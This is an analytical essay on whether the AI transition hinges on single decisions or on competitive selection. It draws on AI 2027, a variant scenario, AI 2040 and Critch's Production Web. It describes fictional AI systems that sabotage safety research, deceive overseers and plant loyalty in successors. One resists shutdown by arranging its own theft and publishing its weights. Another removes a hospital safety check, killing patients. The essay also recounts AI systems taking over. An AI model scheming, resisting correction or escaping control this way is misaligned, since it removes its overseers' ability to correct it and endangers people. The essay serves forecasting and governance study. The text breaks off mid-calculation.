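# Decision Moments and Competitive Selection in Accounts of the AI Transition

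## Two ways to explain how an AI transition turns out

The AI transition is the period in which artificial intelligence systems take over a large share of the work and decisions that people now handle. Forecasters disagree about what will cause the outcome as well as what it will be. In some accounts, the outcome depends on a few choices, such as two governments signing a treaty or a company canceling the release of a model. In others, no single choice matters much. Companies and armies give one task after another to AI because their rivals are doing so, which leads to an outcome that nobody chose.

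An invented company that makes water pumps illustrates the difference. It buys steel, seals and motors from about forty suppliers. The chief executive reads the results of a trial in which an AI system negotiated with six of them. She overrules her head of purchasing, signs a contract with the vendor and lets the system place orders on its own. Most of the purchasing staff leave within the year. Three years later, nobody at the company knows the suppliers well enough to take the job back. If she had sided with her head of purchasing, people would still be buying the parts.

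The industry's trade association might record the same years differently. Sixty companies make pumps. Five of them let AI do their purchasing, pay about four per cent less for parts and cut their prices. Five slower companies lose orders and close. Others copy the leaders, or switch early because they expect to lose orders if they don't. After six years, fifty of the fifty-five surviving companies buy through AI. The chief executive's decision appears only as a table entry, which lists her company as the thirty-first to switch.

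Both tellings concern *delegation*, which means giving an AI system a task or choice that a person used to handle. The story of the signature is a *decision-centred account*, an explanation or forecast in which the outcome depends mainly on one or a few decision moments. A *decision moment* is a datable choice by a named person or body that, if made differently, would have changed the long-run outcome. AI 2027, a 2025 scenario whose two endings diverge at a committee vote, is an example. The trade association's version is a *selection account*, in which the outcome depends mainly on which practices, firms, states or AI systems spread under competition. *Selection* here means that a population changes because some variants survive or are copied more than others. As in biology, it requires variation, inheritance and unequal spread.

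Neither account requires a *misaligned AI*, a system whose goals differ from those its developers or users intended. The purchasing system may do exactly what the company asked. Many scenarios add misalignment, and how so much came to depend on the system then matters much more.

### The same events at two distances

Both accounts can be true. In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) compares them to chemistry and biology, which both describe the human body without contradicting each other. RAAPs are processes that tend to continue whichever agents carry out the steps.

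Which explanation a writer chooses depends a good deal on how closely the writer looks at events. The political scientist Fred Greenstein wrote in *The Impact of Personality on Politics* (1967) that the closer one looks at politicians, the likelier they are to "loom as full-blown individuals". Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, found the same split among people who study technology. Those who reconstruct conversations and abandoned designs tend to conclude that people and ideas steer technology, while those who study long trends tend to conclude that people have little say. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation that runs a podcast, Dafoe compared the disagreement to an imaginary science of waves, in which some scientists explain waves by wind and others by thrown stones. An eccentric colleague then reports that the water always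 stands highest when the Moon is overhead. The others would be wrong to dismiss that pattern merely because nobody can yet explain how the Moon pulls on water.

The two descriptions are compatible, but which one names the cause depends on the outcome being explained. By signing, the chief executive decided the fate of her purchasing staff, the month of the switch and the vendor. She had almost no effect on whether pump makers in general still employ people who know their suppliers, so her signature was not a decision moment for that outcome. People who argue about whether "leaders matter" are often talking about different outcomes.

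### Elimination, imitation and anticipation

Dafoe proposes competition as the missing mechanism. An old reply to technological determinism, the view that technology drives history, is that technology merely opens a door. Dafoe responds that "military–economic competition" forces people through it. *Competitive pressure* here means the loss an actor expects or suffers from not adopting what its rivals adopt. It can work in three ways, which require very different things of the people involved.

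Under *elimination*, actors that do not adopt a practice fail, and the practice becomes common because its users are the ones left. In *Uncertainty, Evolution, and Economic Theory*, the economist Armen Alchian (1950) showed that this can happen without foresight. He imagined thousands of travellers leaving Chicago on roads they pick at random, only one of which has petrol stations. Soon all the traffic still moving is on that road. An onlooker might call those drivers wise, though they were only lucky. If someone moves the petrol to another road, the pattern of traffic changes even though no traveller has changed course.

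Alchian's economic case works the same way. Suppose real wages rise, and every businessman says in a survey that he does not adjust his labour force. Companies that happened to use less labour for each unit of capital now have relatively lower costs, so more of them survive. The industry's average ratio of labour to capital falls even though no company has changed its own ratio. Elimination is therefore the only one of the three routes that doesn't require anyone to choose a response to the pressure, or even to know about it.

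Competitive selection can also have little effect. In the pump industry, the five closures alone would have raised the share of companies that buy through AI from 8 per cent (five of sixty) to 9 per cent (five of fifty-five). The rest of the increase came from forty-five companies where somebody decided to switch.

*Imitation* means that actors copy those who seem to be winning. Alchian treated it as a separate and conscious route, and thought uncertainty was the main reason for it. Managers who cannot work out the best course copy whatever successful firms have in common, which leads them to conventional markups and standard accounting ratios. Copying also spares them decisions of their own that would look inexcusable if they went wrong. But the success they copy may have been luck. Alchian borrowed an illustration from the mathematician Émile Borel, in which two million Parisians pair off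 to match coins, one toss a second for eight hours a day. Each pair stops when the winner of the first toss has lost the lead. After ten years, a hundred or so pairs would still be playing, and one player in each would have been ahead for a decade without any skill. Similarly, a company that copies the purchasing methods of a long-standing market leader may be copying a firm that was only lucky.

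With *anticipation*, actors adopt a practice because they expect to lose otherwise, and they may do so before anyone has lost anything. Dafoe called this "vicarious selection" and compared it to aircraft design, where engineers test wings in a wind tunnel instead of building one aeroplane after another and watching them crash. Governments and companies likewise predict how a contest would go and act on the prediction. *Thinking About Risks From AI* (Zwetsloot and Dafoe, 2019) quotes an example from the former US defence official Bob Work, who thought the United States would take the path to autonomous weapons only if its adversaries did and it found itself at a disadvantage "because they're operating at machine speed".

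Anticipation depends on beliefs, which can be wrong. In *Institutional and Competitive Bandwagons*, Abrahamson and Rosenkopf (1993) built a mathematical model of organisations that feel pressure to adopt an innovation because of the number of others adopting it. Some fear looking different, and others fear below-average performance if the innovation succeeds for their competitors. In the simulations, most organisations could adopt an innovation even when most of them expected to lose by it. Minor differences between groups of organisations also had major effects on whether a bandwagon started and how far it went. These results count against reading "competition will drive it" as "it will happen whatever people do". If small differences can start or stop a bandwagon, a well-timed refusal or announcement might too, so a selection account that relies on anticipation leaves room for decision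 moments.

Many disputes come from mixing these routes. Rob Wiblin, who interviewed Dafoe, objected that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, so it can hardly be choosing its housing policy for fear that France will invade. That seems right as a point about elimination. Dafoe granted that military competition has declined a lot, but he answered mostly in terms of anticipation, since a claim that the country is losing ground to an adversary can still help push domestic reform along. He also conceded that once people have absorbed a threat, an observer can say just as fairly that their ideology drives them rather than the competition.

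Scholars of international relations have a similar disagreement. Kenneth Waltz, whose theory explains the behaviour of states by the system they live in, disliked the assumption that states are rational. Mearsheimer (2009) explains in *Reckless States and Realism* that Waltz relied on selection instead: states often ignore the balance of power, and the system punishes them when they do. Mearsheimer's own theory assumes that great powers think strategically. Both men expect competition to discipline states, but Waltz's theory allows for many governments acting foolishly in the meantime.

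The same confusion arises easily with AI. Suppose someone says that companies "have no choice" about delegating to AI, and someone else replies that no company has yet gone bankrupt for employing people. The reply refutes the claim that competition is eliminating companies that don't delegate, but the first speaker may have meant that executives expect to fall behind if they don't.

### The replacement test and its companion

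The *replacement test* is whether the outcome would change if a different actor held the same position under the same pressures. A companion test is whether it would change if the same actors faced different pressures. Zwetsloot and Dafoe came close to the replacement test with what they call a structural perspective on AI risk. They assume that in many situations, changing one agent's behaviour would leave the level of risk basically the same. They suggest that with an avalanche, it may be more useful to ask how the slope became so steep than what set off the slide.

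Suppose the pump company had a different chief executive but its rivals' prices stayed the same. If the decision-centred account is right, the long-run outcome can differ. If the selection account is right, the new chief executive signs a few months later, or refuses and loses the business to companies that signed. Now suppose the original chief executive remained but the pressure changed, say through a law that makes directors personally liable for any order no human approved. On the selection account, delegation should slow across the industry, even with the same people in charge. On the decision-centred account, the enthusiasts should find a way round the law and the sceptics should go on refusing, much as before. Real cases can respond to both changes, which means that people and pressures both affected the outcome. A case that responds to neither probably has another cause, such as the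 falling price of the technology.

The replacement test depends on who the imagined replacement is, because almost any outcome changes if a saint or a fool takes the job. The Strategist's *How much does Trump matter?* describes a stricter method, from a book on how the "American era" began a century ago, which is to imagine at each turning point that the president's most plausible contender had been in office instead. For a company, that would be the runner-up in the board's search. But a board that is worried about costs will shortlist people who are keen to cut them, so cost pressure has already influenced who the runner-up is, and the test can't fully separate its effect from the person's.

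Whether an outcome is attributed to pressure or to a person's choice can depend heavily on whose position is tested, as a real accident shows. In early 2018 a self-driving Uber car killed a person. Commentators first blamed its vision system, but as Zwetsloot and Dafoe recount, investigators established that the car had detected the victim early enough for emergency braking to prevent the crash. Engineers had switched off the emergency brake because they feared that an over-sensitive one would make the car look bad next to its competitors. They were also anxious to impress a new chief executive who was reportedly thinking of cutting their unit. Other engineers in that position might well have done the same, but the pressure on them came partly from the chief executive's own choice, and one with no thought of closing the unit might have removed much of it.

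The answer also depends on circumstances. According to an essay on the political science site Good Authority, leaders are interchangeable when decisions are routine, and also when the "room is on fire", in Robert Jervis's phrase, because everybody runs for the door. Individual character matters in the wide range of situations in between. Dafoe, though interested in long trends, thinks that a lot depends in crises on who is in the room and what ideas they brought with them. The two views are compatible because most crises, unlike a fire, leave several courses of action open. The test therefore depends on how many courses of action a person could take and still keep the position.

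The companion test can draw on evidence about whole countries. In *Technological Change and the International System*, Milner and Solstad argue that competition among states affects how willing leaders are to enact policies that speed up the adoption of technology. On this view, countries adopt technology to avoid being vulnerable to attack or coercion. If so, the same government should adopt it faster when the world is more competitive.

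### What each account recommends

If a few decision moments settle the outcome, it makes sense to advise or persuade the people who will make those decisions, or to get better people appointed. Dafoe gave this as a reason for leaving the research centre he had founded to join DeepMind, where he wanted to advise its leaders from the inside and strengthen those whose character he trusted. If competitive selection settles the outcome, most of that effort is wasted, because the next person in the job will face the same pressures. It is then more useful to change what competition rewards. Laws and liability can do this within a country, since they bind every competitor at once. Zwetsloot and Dafoe point out that it is harder between countries, because no authority stands above them all, but that states have managed it before, for instance with the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer.

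When competition works by eliminating companies that hold back, persuading one company to hold back does little except remove that company. But if companies push ahead because they anticipate that their rivals will, reliable news that those rivals are holding back may be enough to restrain them.

Some critics object on moral grounds that selection accounts give people an excuse. An executive who says that competition left no choice has still made one, and talk of inevitability can discourage citizens from asking for anything else. Dafoe replies that a naive picture of what can be changed serves people who want to change history badly, because they will spend their effort where the system resists change most. That is a fair point, but the executive is still responsible for the decision, whether or not someone else would have made the same one.

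A single action can be of both kinds. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the writing of AI 2027, discussed how the United States and China might agree to slow AI development. Particular leaders would have to sign such an agreement, so it would be a decision moment if it worked. It would also work by easing competitive pressure, since each side would have less reason to fear the other's next model. Zwetsloot and Dafoe write that such arrangements require a shared definition of the problem, agreement on limits, technical means of monitoring compliance, and political means of punishing violations.

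## AI 2027 and its sequels: futures that turn on a committee vote or a treaty

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, April 2025) is the best-known recent scenario with a decision moment at its centre. It describes month by month how a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds AI systems that overtake its own researchers. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, directs the AI Futures Project, the non-profit that produced the scenario. Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the text in a livelier style, said in the podcast episode *2027 Intelligence Explosion* that the group wanted to supply the "transitional fossils" between the AI of 2025 and superintelligence, meaning AI much better than the best people at every mental task. The group thought 2027 was the single most likely year for AI to reach human level, though its median estimates were somewhat later.

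AI 2027 follows one path until October 2027, when a committee votes on whether to keep using OpenBrain's most capable system. It then splits into two endings. In one, AI kills almost everyone in mid-2030. In the other, most people live in comfort, and the few who direct the AI hold more power than anyone else.

### From a race to a vote

Competitive pressure drives most of the plot up to the vote. OpenBrain wants to beat its American rivals, which are three to nine months behind, and DeepCent, the leading Chinese company, so it concentrates on AI that speeds up AI research. In early 2026 its system Agent-1 speeds up research on better algorithms by 50%. Agent-2 triples the pace a year later, and China steals its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Once Agent-3 has taken over the coding, most of OpenBrain's researchers can no longer contribute usefully. By September 2027, 300,000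 copies of Agent-4 are working at about fifty times human speed, and the company makes a year of algorithmic progress every week.

Agent-4 is misaligned. Its training mostly rewarded success at hard tasks. A small part aimed at honesty, but outside a narrow range of checkable subjects, training could not distinguish honest claims from claims that only looked honest. Agent-4 ends up with the goal of pushing AI research forward, and it treats OpenBrain's rules as an annoyance. OpenBrain has put it to work on a successor, Agent-5, which Agent-4 plans to make loyal to itself.

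The company finds circumstantial evidence against Agent-4. Agent-3, which monitors it, finds that copies of Agent-4 do better at some safety research after random noise is added to them, as if the undisturbed copies were using some of their ability to sabotage the work. Probes of the network's internal activity also show Agent-4 thinking about deception and takeover when its task gives it no reason to. Each finding could have an innocent explanation, and such probes are prone to false alarms. The safety researchers circulate a memo asking to shelve Agent-4 until they know more. The company's leaders are interested, but their rival DeepCent is only two months behind.

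A whistleblower leaks the memo to the *New York Times*. Congress issues subpoenas and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House considers replacing OpenBrain's chief executive, gives up when employees protest, and creates an Oversight Committee of company leaders and government officials. The worried researchers ask the committee to stop all internal use of Agent-4. Their opponents answer that the evidence is inconclusive, and that slowing down would give away the American lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project or negotiated a treaty at the last minute. The chief executive suggests extra safety training and closer monitoring, which would let the company continue at almost full speed.

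OpenBrain still leads DeepCent, so the pressure on the committee comes from the prospect of losing that lead. Its members have to guess how far a delay would set OpenBrain back and how dangerous Agent-4 is, and they disagree.

### Six votes to four

The committee votes 6–4 in both endings, to keep using Agent-4 in the race ending and to slow down and reassess in the slowdown ending. Two members changing sides would be enough to change the ending. Kokotajlo and colleagues attribute the vote to slow down to public pressure and the members' own fears of misalignment. The public pressure is the same in the race ending, however, so the difference must lie in how a couple of people weigh it. Within the story, the vote passes the replacement test, because two different members under the same pressures could have changed the outcome. But the writers built that result into the story, so it is not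 evidence that a real committee would have so much influence.

After the vote to continue, OpenBrain applies quick fixes that make the warning signs go away. Agent-4 builds Agent-5, which gains more autonomy by arranging for the committee to see reassuring evidence. China, now three months behind and also afraid of misalignment, offers large concessions for a treaty to pause AI development, but the President turns it down because America is winning. During 2028, AI takes over much of the economy and moves into the armed forces on both sides. In 2029, the two countries agree to replace their AIs with a joint successor, Consensus-1, which secretly serves the misaligned AIs that negotiated the deal. In mid-2030, Consensus-1 kills almost everyone with biological weapons because people are in the way of its factories.

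After the vote to slow down, OpenBrain first locks the shared memory through which the copies of Agent-4 communicate. Researchers then question the copies in isolation, and the copies contradict one another, which gives the company enough evidence to shut Agent-4 down. Its replacement, Safer-1, reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up research only twentyfold, against seventyfold for Agent-4. By December OpenBrain has lost its lead because of the delay, as opponents of a slowdown had warned. The President compensates by using the Defense Production Act, a law that lets the government direct private industry, to close five trailing American projects and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. The company's share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20 to 50 per cent.

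This vote does not end the race. American and Chinese diplomats discuss a treaty in December 2027 but agree on nothing. Two months later, the President decides to try to defeat China outright. In April 2028, some researchers beg for more time to check Safer-4, the first superintelligence, and do not get it. Things go well largely because OpenBrain has found a training method that works, with the help of hundreds of newly recruited researchers and a model whose reasoning they can read. DeepCent suspects its own AI is also misaligned, but it cannot slow down without falling further behind. It adopts a quick safety method that seems good to everyone present, and the method fails. OpenBrain could be cautious because it was ahead and its government was able to hand over its rivals' computers.

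Many events in AI 2027 happen whichever way the committee votes. In both endings, AI directs the building of robot factories in special economic zones, governments rely on AI advice, and people lose their jobs while the economy booms. AIs also negotiate a treaty that installs Consensus-1. The vote decides whose goals Consensus-1 will serve, so it is a decision moment for human survival, but it has much less effect on how far people delegate to AI.

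Kokotajlo and colleagues did not think the two endings were equally likely. They wrote the race ending first, based on what seemed most plausible to them, drawing among other things on about 25 tabletop exercises in which participants play governments, companies or AI systems. They then returned to the branching point and looked for the likeliest way for humans to stay in control. That ending went through several versions. It shows how people might reach a good outcome, but gives no reason to think that a committee would be as likely to vote one way as the other. Kokotajlo and colleagues did not recommend it as a plan, although they thought the vote to slow down was the better choice.

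One reader doubted that a system as capable as Agent-4 would let the committee act against it. One of the scenario's writers replied that Agent-4 might be superb at research but much weaker at corporate politics, and that the committee might lock the shared memory before Agent-4 heard of the decision. The reader asked how anyone could hide the preparations from the system in charge of cybersecurity. The writer said that nothing like this had happened in the group's exercises, and acknowledged that part of the objection might simply be a reason to consider the slowdown ending less likely.

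### Trust handoff and decision handoff

If Agent-4 could have stopped the committee, the vote may have come too late to matter. The AI Futures Project later proposed two terms for this problem in a draft essay, *Types of Handoff to AIs*. A *trust handoff* happens when AI systems become able to seize control, so people have to rely on them not to try. A *decision handoff* happens when AI systems start making the important choices in practice, even if people still formally approve those choices.

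Both already happen on a small scale. A programmer who lets an AI write most of a program may be trusting it not to insert security holes that the programmer would never notice. If the programmer also accepts nearly every suggestion at the press of a key, the AI is in effect making the decisions too. The essay compares the large-scale version to a child king who leaves the kingdom to his grand vizier. The king still has legal authority, but predicting whether the kingdom will invade its neighbour requires studying the vizier.

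The essay dates the trust handoff in the race ending of *AI 2027* to around September 2027, a month before the vote, and treats it as the point of no return. By then Agent-4 is involved in its own network security, advises the company's leaders and is designing Agent-5. If September really was the point of no return, the outcome no longer depended on the October vote, so the vote was not a decision moment. But both endings share the same September, and in one of them the company shuts Agent-4 down. The race ending's narrator also gives a later date, calling December 2027 probably the last month in which humans had a plausible chance of controlling their future.

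These dates are easier to reconcile if a trust handoff means only that people could no longer be sure of stopping an AI that resisted. After September the committee can still stop Agent-4 if it resists little, as happens in the slowdown ending. The vote still matters on this reading, but its success depends partly on how Agent-4 responds.

In AI 2027, OpenBrain puts Agent-4 in charge of its cybersecurity in September, without a vote and before the Oversight Committee exists. This is ordinary delegation under competitive pressure. OpenBrain does it because Agent-4 is better at hacking than any person and because the company fears Chinese infiltration.

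The decision handoff comes later. By July 2028 in the slowdown ending, the committee still has formal authority over Safer-4, but its members raise no objections to the complex treaty Safer-4 has negotiated with its Chinese counterpart. According to the essay, whenever they objected in the past, Safer-4 patiently explained why they were wrong, and they came to agree, having only wasted time. Nine months after its 6–4 vote, the committee is close to a formality. Its choice still plainly counts in September 2028, however, when enough members vote to keep superhuman AI from favouring one side in the presidential election.

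The AI Futures Project expects most of the powerful people in charge of AI to trust AI systems too early, when those systems might be scheming against them. It also expects these people to hand over decisions too late, keeping a person "in the loop" long after that person has started mostly slowing things down.

A commenter questioned whether a trust handoff is an event at all. A company's employees could destroy it if they all decided to, but people do not usually say its shareholders have handed trust to the staff. The commenter also doubted that anyone would ever make a decision that clearly felt like handing over trust. One of the essay's writers liked the comparison and said they were now somewhat dissatisfied with their own terms and would welcome others. They denied that the concepts were unfalsifiable but agreed that it would be nice if they were easier to measure. They did not address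 the doubt that anyone would knowingly make the decision.

That is a serious objection to a decision-centred account, which needs a choice that can be dated. The commenter suggested asking instead how much oversight there is, how good the checks are and how far power is concentrated in a single AI, and added that competition tempts people to skimp on the checks. By those measures, people can lose control gradually, much as a board may stop interfering with a chief executive it considers a genius. OpenBrain's leaders lose control of Agent-4 in this way, through a security arrangement that seemed sensible at the time.

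### A shutdown that comes too late

Early in 2026, a researcher in an AI safety training programme wrote a variant of the story with the AI Futures Project's help. It makes two main changes. OpenBrain now has two strong American rivals, NeuroMorph and Elaris Labs, both only one month behind, and Agent-4 now resists being shut down instead of accepting it.

With rivals so close, companies release products sooner. Executives at all three argue about whether their models need more work, and those who fear losing customers and investors win. NeuroMorph's model then updates the software that dispenses medication in a hospital network and removes a safety check to make it faster, which kills four patients in intensive care. The company responds by raising the share of its computing power that goes to safety from 4 to 9 per cent. Elaris spends 7 per cent, and OpenBrain, the leader, only 3. Elaris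 at first refuses to use a faster form of reasoning that people cannot read, because it makes cheating harder to catch. It falls behind and adopts the method by August, though with monitoring techniques borrowed from NeuroMorph.

The rivals also give the government an alternative to Agent-4. After the memo leaks, the President orders Agent-4 and Elaris's model, Elara-3, to test each other for misalignment. The experts assessing the results conclude that Agent-4 is more likely misaligned than not, and the President orders OpenBrain to terminate it. The United States then falls behind China for the first time. But it can build on Elara-3, which looks more trustworthy as testing continues, and by December the United States has narrowly regained the lead.

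The order comes too late to get rid of Agent-4. Expecting trouble, Agent-4 has already let Chinese hackers steal a copy of itself and formed an alliance with DeepCent's AI. In November it publishes its own weights online and offers its services to several dozen governments. More than a dozen, including Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan, refuse American inspections and begin using it, many because they fear the United States will leave them behind. An Iranian drone attack on an American data centre brings the world close to war before the AIs reach a settlement. DeepCent's AI gets half of outer space, Agent-4 gets a quarter, and Elara-3 manages the last quarter for the United States and its allies.

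An American president therefore makes much the same choice as in the slowdown ending, but the result is worse. Most of the damage comes from Agent-4's resistance, since it could have arranged its own theft even with only one American company in the race. The additional rivals push unsafe products onto the market, but they also make it possible to give up Agent-4 without permanently losing the lead. The scenario changes both Agent-4's resistance and the number of rivals, along with smaller conditions such as a more competent government and somewhat easier alignment, so readers cannot cleanly separate their effects.

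In this version, competitive selection plays a larger role once Agent-4 has spread beyond OpenBrain. Governments that feel weak adopt it for protection, and each adoption increases its influence. The researcher was still surprised at how closely the end resembled the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*, down to a treaty enforced by an AI called Consensus-1, and wondered whether this reflected a lack of imagination or some real feature of the problem. The researcher also thought the treaty could plausibly collapse, and chose the branch where it holds partly because it was easier to work out.

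### A treaty that buys ten years

The AI Futures Project's next scenario, *AI 2040* (July 2026), centres on a treaty. It presents "Plan A", which the group explicitly calls a recommendation, not a prediction. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the American and Chinese governments intervene and delay it until 2040. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, describes the method as "scenario scrutiny", which means testing a policy by working out in detail how it might unfold.

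An outside reader's *Executive summary* describes how the United States and China agree to pause research that makes AI more capable, and the rest of the world follows. Each country declares its computing infrastructure, and all training of new models stops. After long negotiations, training resumes under rules that require the leading companies to publish their algorithms and give outsiders access to their models. An arrangement for "Mutually Assured Compute Destruction" is supposed to keep the progress reversible.

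*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes how the United States and China could track each other's chips without relying on each other's word. Each country's auditors check technology installed at the other's declared data centres, and other auditors watch the chip factories to see where new chips go. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips were at sites it could inspect, and China would know where almost all American chips were.

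In the plan, AI keeps spreading under the treaty, and only 8 per cent of Americans do paid work by the mid-2030s. The world passes control to AI in 2040, after years of work on alignment. Unlike OpenBrain's leaders, the people in this scenario know they are handing over control and choose when to do it.

A treaty based on counting chips eases competitive pressure only as long as dangerous AI needs many of them, and some readers doubted that controlling chips would be enough. In a discussion under the AI Futures Project's announcement, one argued that researchers might publish an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI could run on modest hardware, and that governments should therefore restrict the spread of ideas as well. A member of the project replied that the plan already includes measures to slow progress in algorithms, and that restricting speech would make it harder for the public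 to judge the risks, but was open to harsher measures if there were the political will. The reader also proposed that American and Chinese officials oversee each other's laboratories. Another participant objected that if both governments knew of such an algorithm, each could run it in secret.

Decisions would still matter after the treaty was signed. One critic noticed that in most of the failures the project itself lists, the monitoring works but people ignore the results. Regulators defer to companies, officials approve safety arguments because they want to succeed, or a leader decides to break away and dares the others to respond. The threat of destroying a cheat's computers might deter a leader from breaking away, but it would not stop regulators from being too trusting.

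Another reader objected that the plan does not state its political assumptions. American leaders would have to believe by 2028 that superintelligence is coming and that policy on it must account for China, but most politicians treat AI and China as separate subjects. The reader also asked why the scenarios leave out a government takeover of the AI companies, arguing that candidates competing to sound tough on an unpopular industry have good reason to propose one and that the United States went further when it banned alcohol. If so, competition for votes could produce a policy that nobody in the AI industry or the safety community had planned.

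Kokotajlo told Axios for its *First look* (2026) that the group should recommend the course it believes in, even though its readers will probably ignore the advice. Later that month, Fortune (2026) reported that more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had asked the US government to help build the tools for a slowdown.

### The commissioned critique

The AI Futures Project also paid for criticism of its plan. A part-time consultant had spent much of a year suggesting improvements to the scenario. The group then asked the consultant to write up any remaining objections for publication with the launch, and did not review the text first.

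One objection is that the plan mixes forecast and recommendation, so readers can't tell which parts its writers want and which they included for realism. The handover in 2040 might be the best future they can imagine, or only the best one they think is politically possible. In the scenario, alignment becomes a science in 2038 and AI takes over two years later, leaving ordinary people little time to understand what is happening, let alone consent to it. The consultant wanted a much slower handover and had advised the group to remove every date after the treaty.

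The consultant also thought that the plan focuses too much on rivalry between countries and too little on their domestic politics. Republicans remember social media companies censoring them, and Democrats fear the power of technology billionaires. China's leaders worry about keeping control of their own population. As AI grows stronger, leaders in both countries may fear that it will weaken their position at home and become cautious even without a treaty. The consultant would therefore build any international deal on existing domestic regulation. A deal imposed from the top could become a way to consolidate power at home.

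As historical support, the consultant noted that civil rights and the Vietnam War preoccupied Americans even at the height of the Cold War. A reader noticed that Vietnam is an odd example of a domestic issue. The broader claim is plausible, but public fear doesn't necessarily make a government cautious. In *AI 2027*, the White House faces a furious public and still concentrates on beating China.

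The consultant's strongest charge is that talk of a race can help cause one. The plan assumes that the United States and China will compete unless a verifiable treaty restrains them, which makes trust look naive and racing look normal. The consultant compared this to the reasoning of the mathematician John von Neumann, who favoured a preemptive nuclear attack on the Soviet Union. His account of what rivals must do left out the many practical obstacles that kept the two powers from doing it.

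This charge has force if governments race because of what they expect their rivals to do, since a persuasive story about an inevitable race can change those expectations. Axios reports that Vice President JD Vance read the group's first story, but whether it made him or anyone else more inclined to race is unknown. The treaty in Plan A addresses the danger the consultant describes, because inspections would let each government check whether its fears were justified.

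Last, the consultant doubted that AI would become powerful as suddenly as the plan assumes. AI test scores had risen extremely fast by July 2026, but the effects outside the AI companies seemed modest by comparison. The consultant expected the AI industry to gain power gradually. In ten to twenty years, control over AI might matter about as much in world politics as control over the American or Chinese military does now.

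Kokotajlo replied that he was generally sympathetic to the criticisms but rejected the charge that his group had accepted a sudden takeoff uncritically, pointing to forecasts going back to 2021. He said he had overestimated AI's powers of persuasion but underestimated its contribution to economic growth, and that AI companies' revenue had risen faster than *AI 2027* predicted. He also thought the consultant was looking for effects in the wrong place. Companies were already using AI to speed up their AI research, which he considered probably the most important effect.

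The disagreement about speed matters because a single vote or treaty can settle more if AI advances quickly. If AI goes from matching the best researchers to surpassing everyone within a few months, very few people will have time to react, and ten committee members might decide the outcome. Americans will hold at least two presidential elections if the AI industry instead gains power over ten or twenty years, and later leaders will have chances to reverse the committee's decision.

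## The Production Web: a future in which no single company's choice matters

The Production Web is a story that Critch, an AI researcher, published in March 2021 in *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Companies in the story hand their work to AI because their competitors are doing so, until the economy can run without people and people die out. Nobody in it has the power of the two committee members in *AI 2027*, who could have saved humanity by voting differently.

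The Production Web story begins with an algorithm that combines language processing with planning. Several technology companies use it to build "management assistants", which read a company's accounts and messages and recommend more profitable decisions. Managers discover that the software can direct their staff without them. Companies that automate few of their decisions fall behind, so automation spreads through nearly every industry, and some companies automate even the chief executive's job.

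The most automated companies also negotiate fastest, and they trade more and more with one another. Suppliers of materials, builders, landowners and utilities deal with a new kind of manufacturer whose robots can make almost anything. Together they form the production web, a network that needs nothing from companies outside it. One member builds an engineering assistant that can upgrade the management assistant. Within a few years, most of these companies have retired their human workers with generous packages and replaced them with software and robots.

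Oversight fails gradually. Human-run banks are too slow for the web, so its companies switch to digital currencies, and auditors lose the paper trail. Board members can't tell whether their own companies are serving people or only appeasing them. Lawyers struggle to prove harm in court while consumers enjoy plenty of cheap goods. By the time people agree that the companies are working against human survival, the factories are well defended and everyone depends on them. The companies no longer need to keep people content, and they go on producing until too little farmland, drinking water and oxygen remain for humans to live.

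### The same ending with a different cast

Critch tells the story in four versions, three slow and one fast. In version 1a, the one above, managers automate their jobs first. In version 1b, engineers do. Technology companies sell coding assistants, some customers use them to build negotiating software, and a tool that replaces managers arrives only later. In version 1c, managers again go first, but this time banks automate themselves to keep up with the web's payments. Governments also do better at first, and demand detailed reports on what the companies spend and why. Then some countries relax their rules to attract the companies, and their economies boom. Stricter countries follow or lose importance. Some people ask their governments to shut the web down, but no government can find a way to do it without a civil war. All four versions end in extinction. In the fast one, 1d, automated trading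 organisations begin covering the Earth with factories early in their second year.

Together, the stories therefore serve as a replacement test. Critch replaces managers with engineers and slow banks with adaptable ones, keeps the competitive pressure the same, and gets the same result. He illustrates such robust agent-agnostic processes (RAAPs) with a group of friends walking to a restaurant. The process is *robust* because if one friend gets distracted, the others keep walking and the straggler catches up. It is *agent-agnostic* because different friends can take the lead without changing where the group ends up. Critch adds that persuading the whole group to eat elsewhere may be easier than persuading one person to leave it. He thinks the same may be true of AI, where reforming or closing one company could be harder, and less useful, than changing the conditions for all of them.

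A robust process probably has a *control loop*, a mechanism that corrects departures from a course, as a thermostat does for room temperature. Competitive pressure does this in the Production Web, where a company that keeps its human managers loses business and then automates or shrinks. The correction depends on speed and cost, so it works equally well whichever job AI takes over first. Critch does not think all such processes are harmful, and he supports proposals for a market in which private regulators would compete to control AI risks.

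In *Flash War*, a shorter story in the same essay, two countries threaten each other with annihilation and build systems to detect attacks. In one version the system retaliates automatically, and in the other human officers watch the screen under public orders to retaliate. A false alarm kills everyone in both versions, but in the second this happens only because the officers obey. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov saw a similar warning, of American missiles, but judged it false and reported a malfunction.

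The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano had described a similar decline in *What failure looks like* (2019). He expected AI to become very good at pursuing goals that people can easily measure, such as fewer reported crimes, but not nearly as good at achieving what people actually want, such as fewer crimes. Human reasoning would slowly lose its influence over society, perhaps without any moment at which people agreed that things had gone wrong. Some states might slow down, but they would quickly fall behind economically and militarily.

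### How long competition takes

Critch gives few dates for the slow versions of his story, but how much people can do depends on how fast it unfolds. A simple calculation shows how widely that speed can vary. Suppose companies that delegate to AI start with 5 per cent of a market, and each quarter their sales grow by a factor of 1.05 relative to everyone else's. The odds, meaning the delegating companies' share divided by everyone else's, start at 5/95, or 1/19. For these companies to reach 95 per cent of the market, the odds have to rise to 95/5, or 19, which is an increase by a factor of 19 × 19 = 361.

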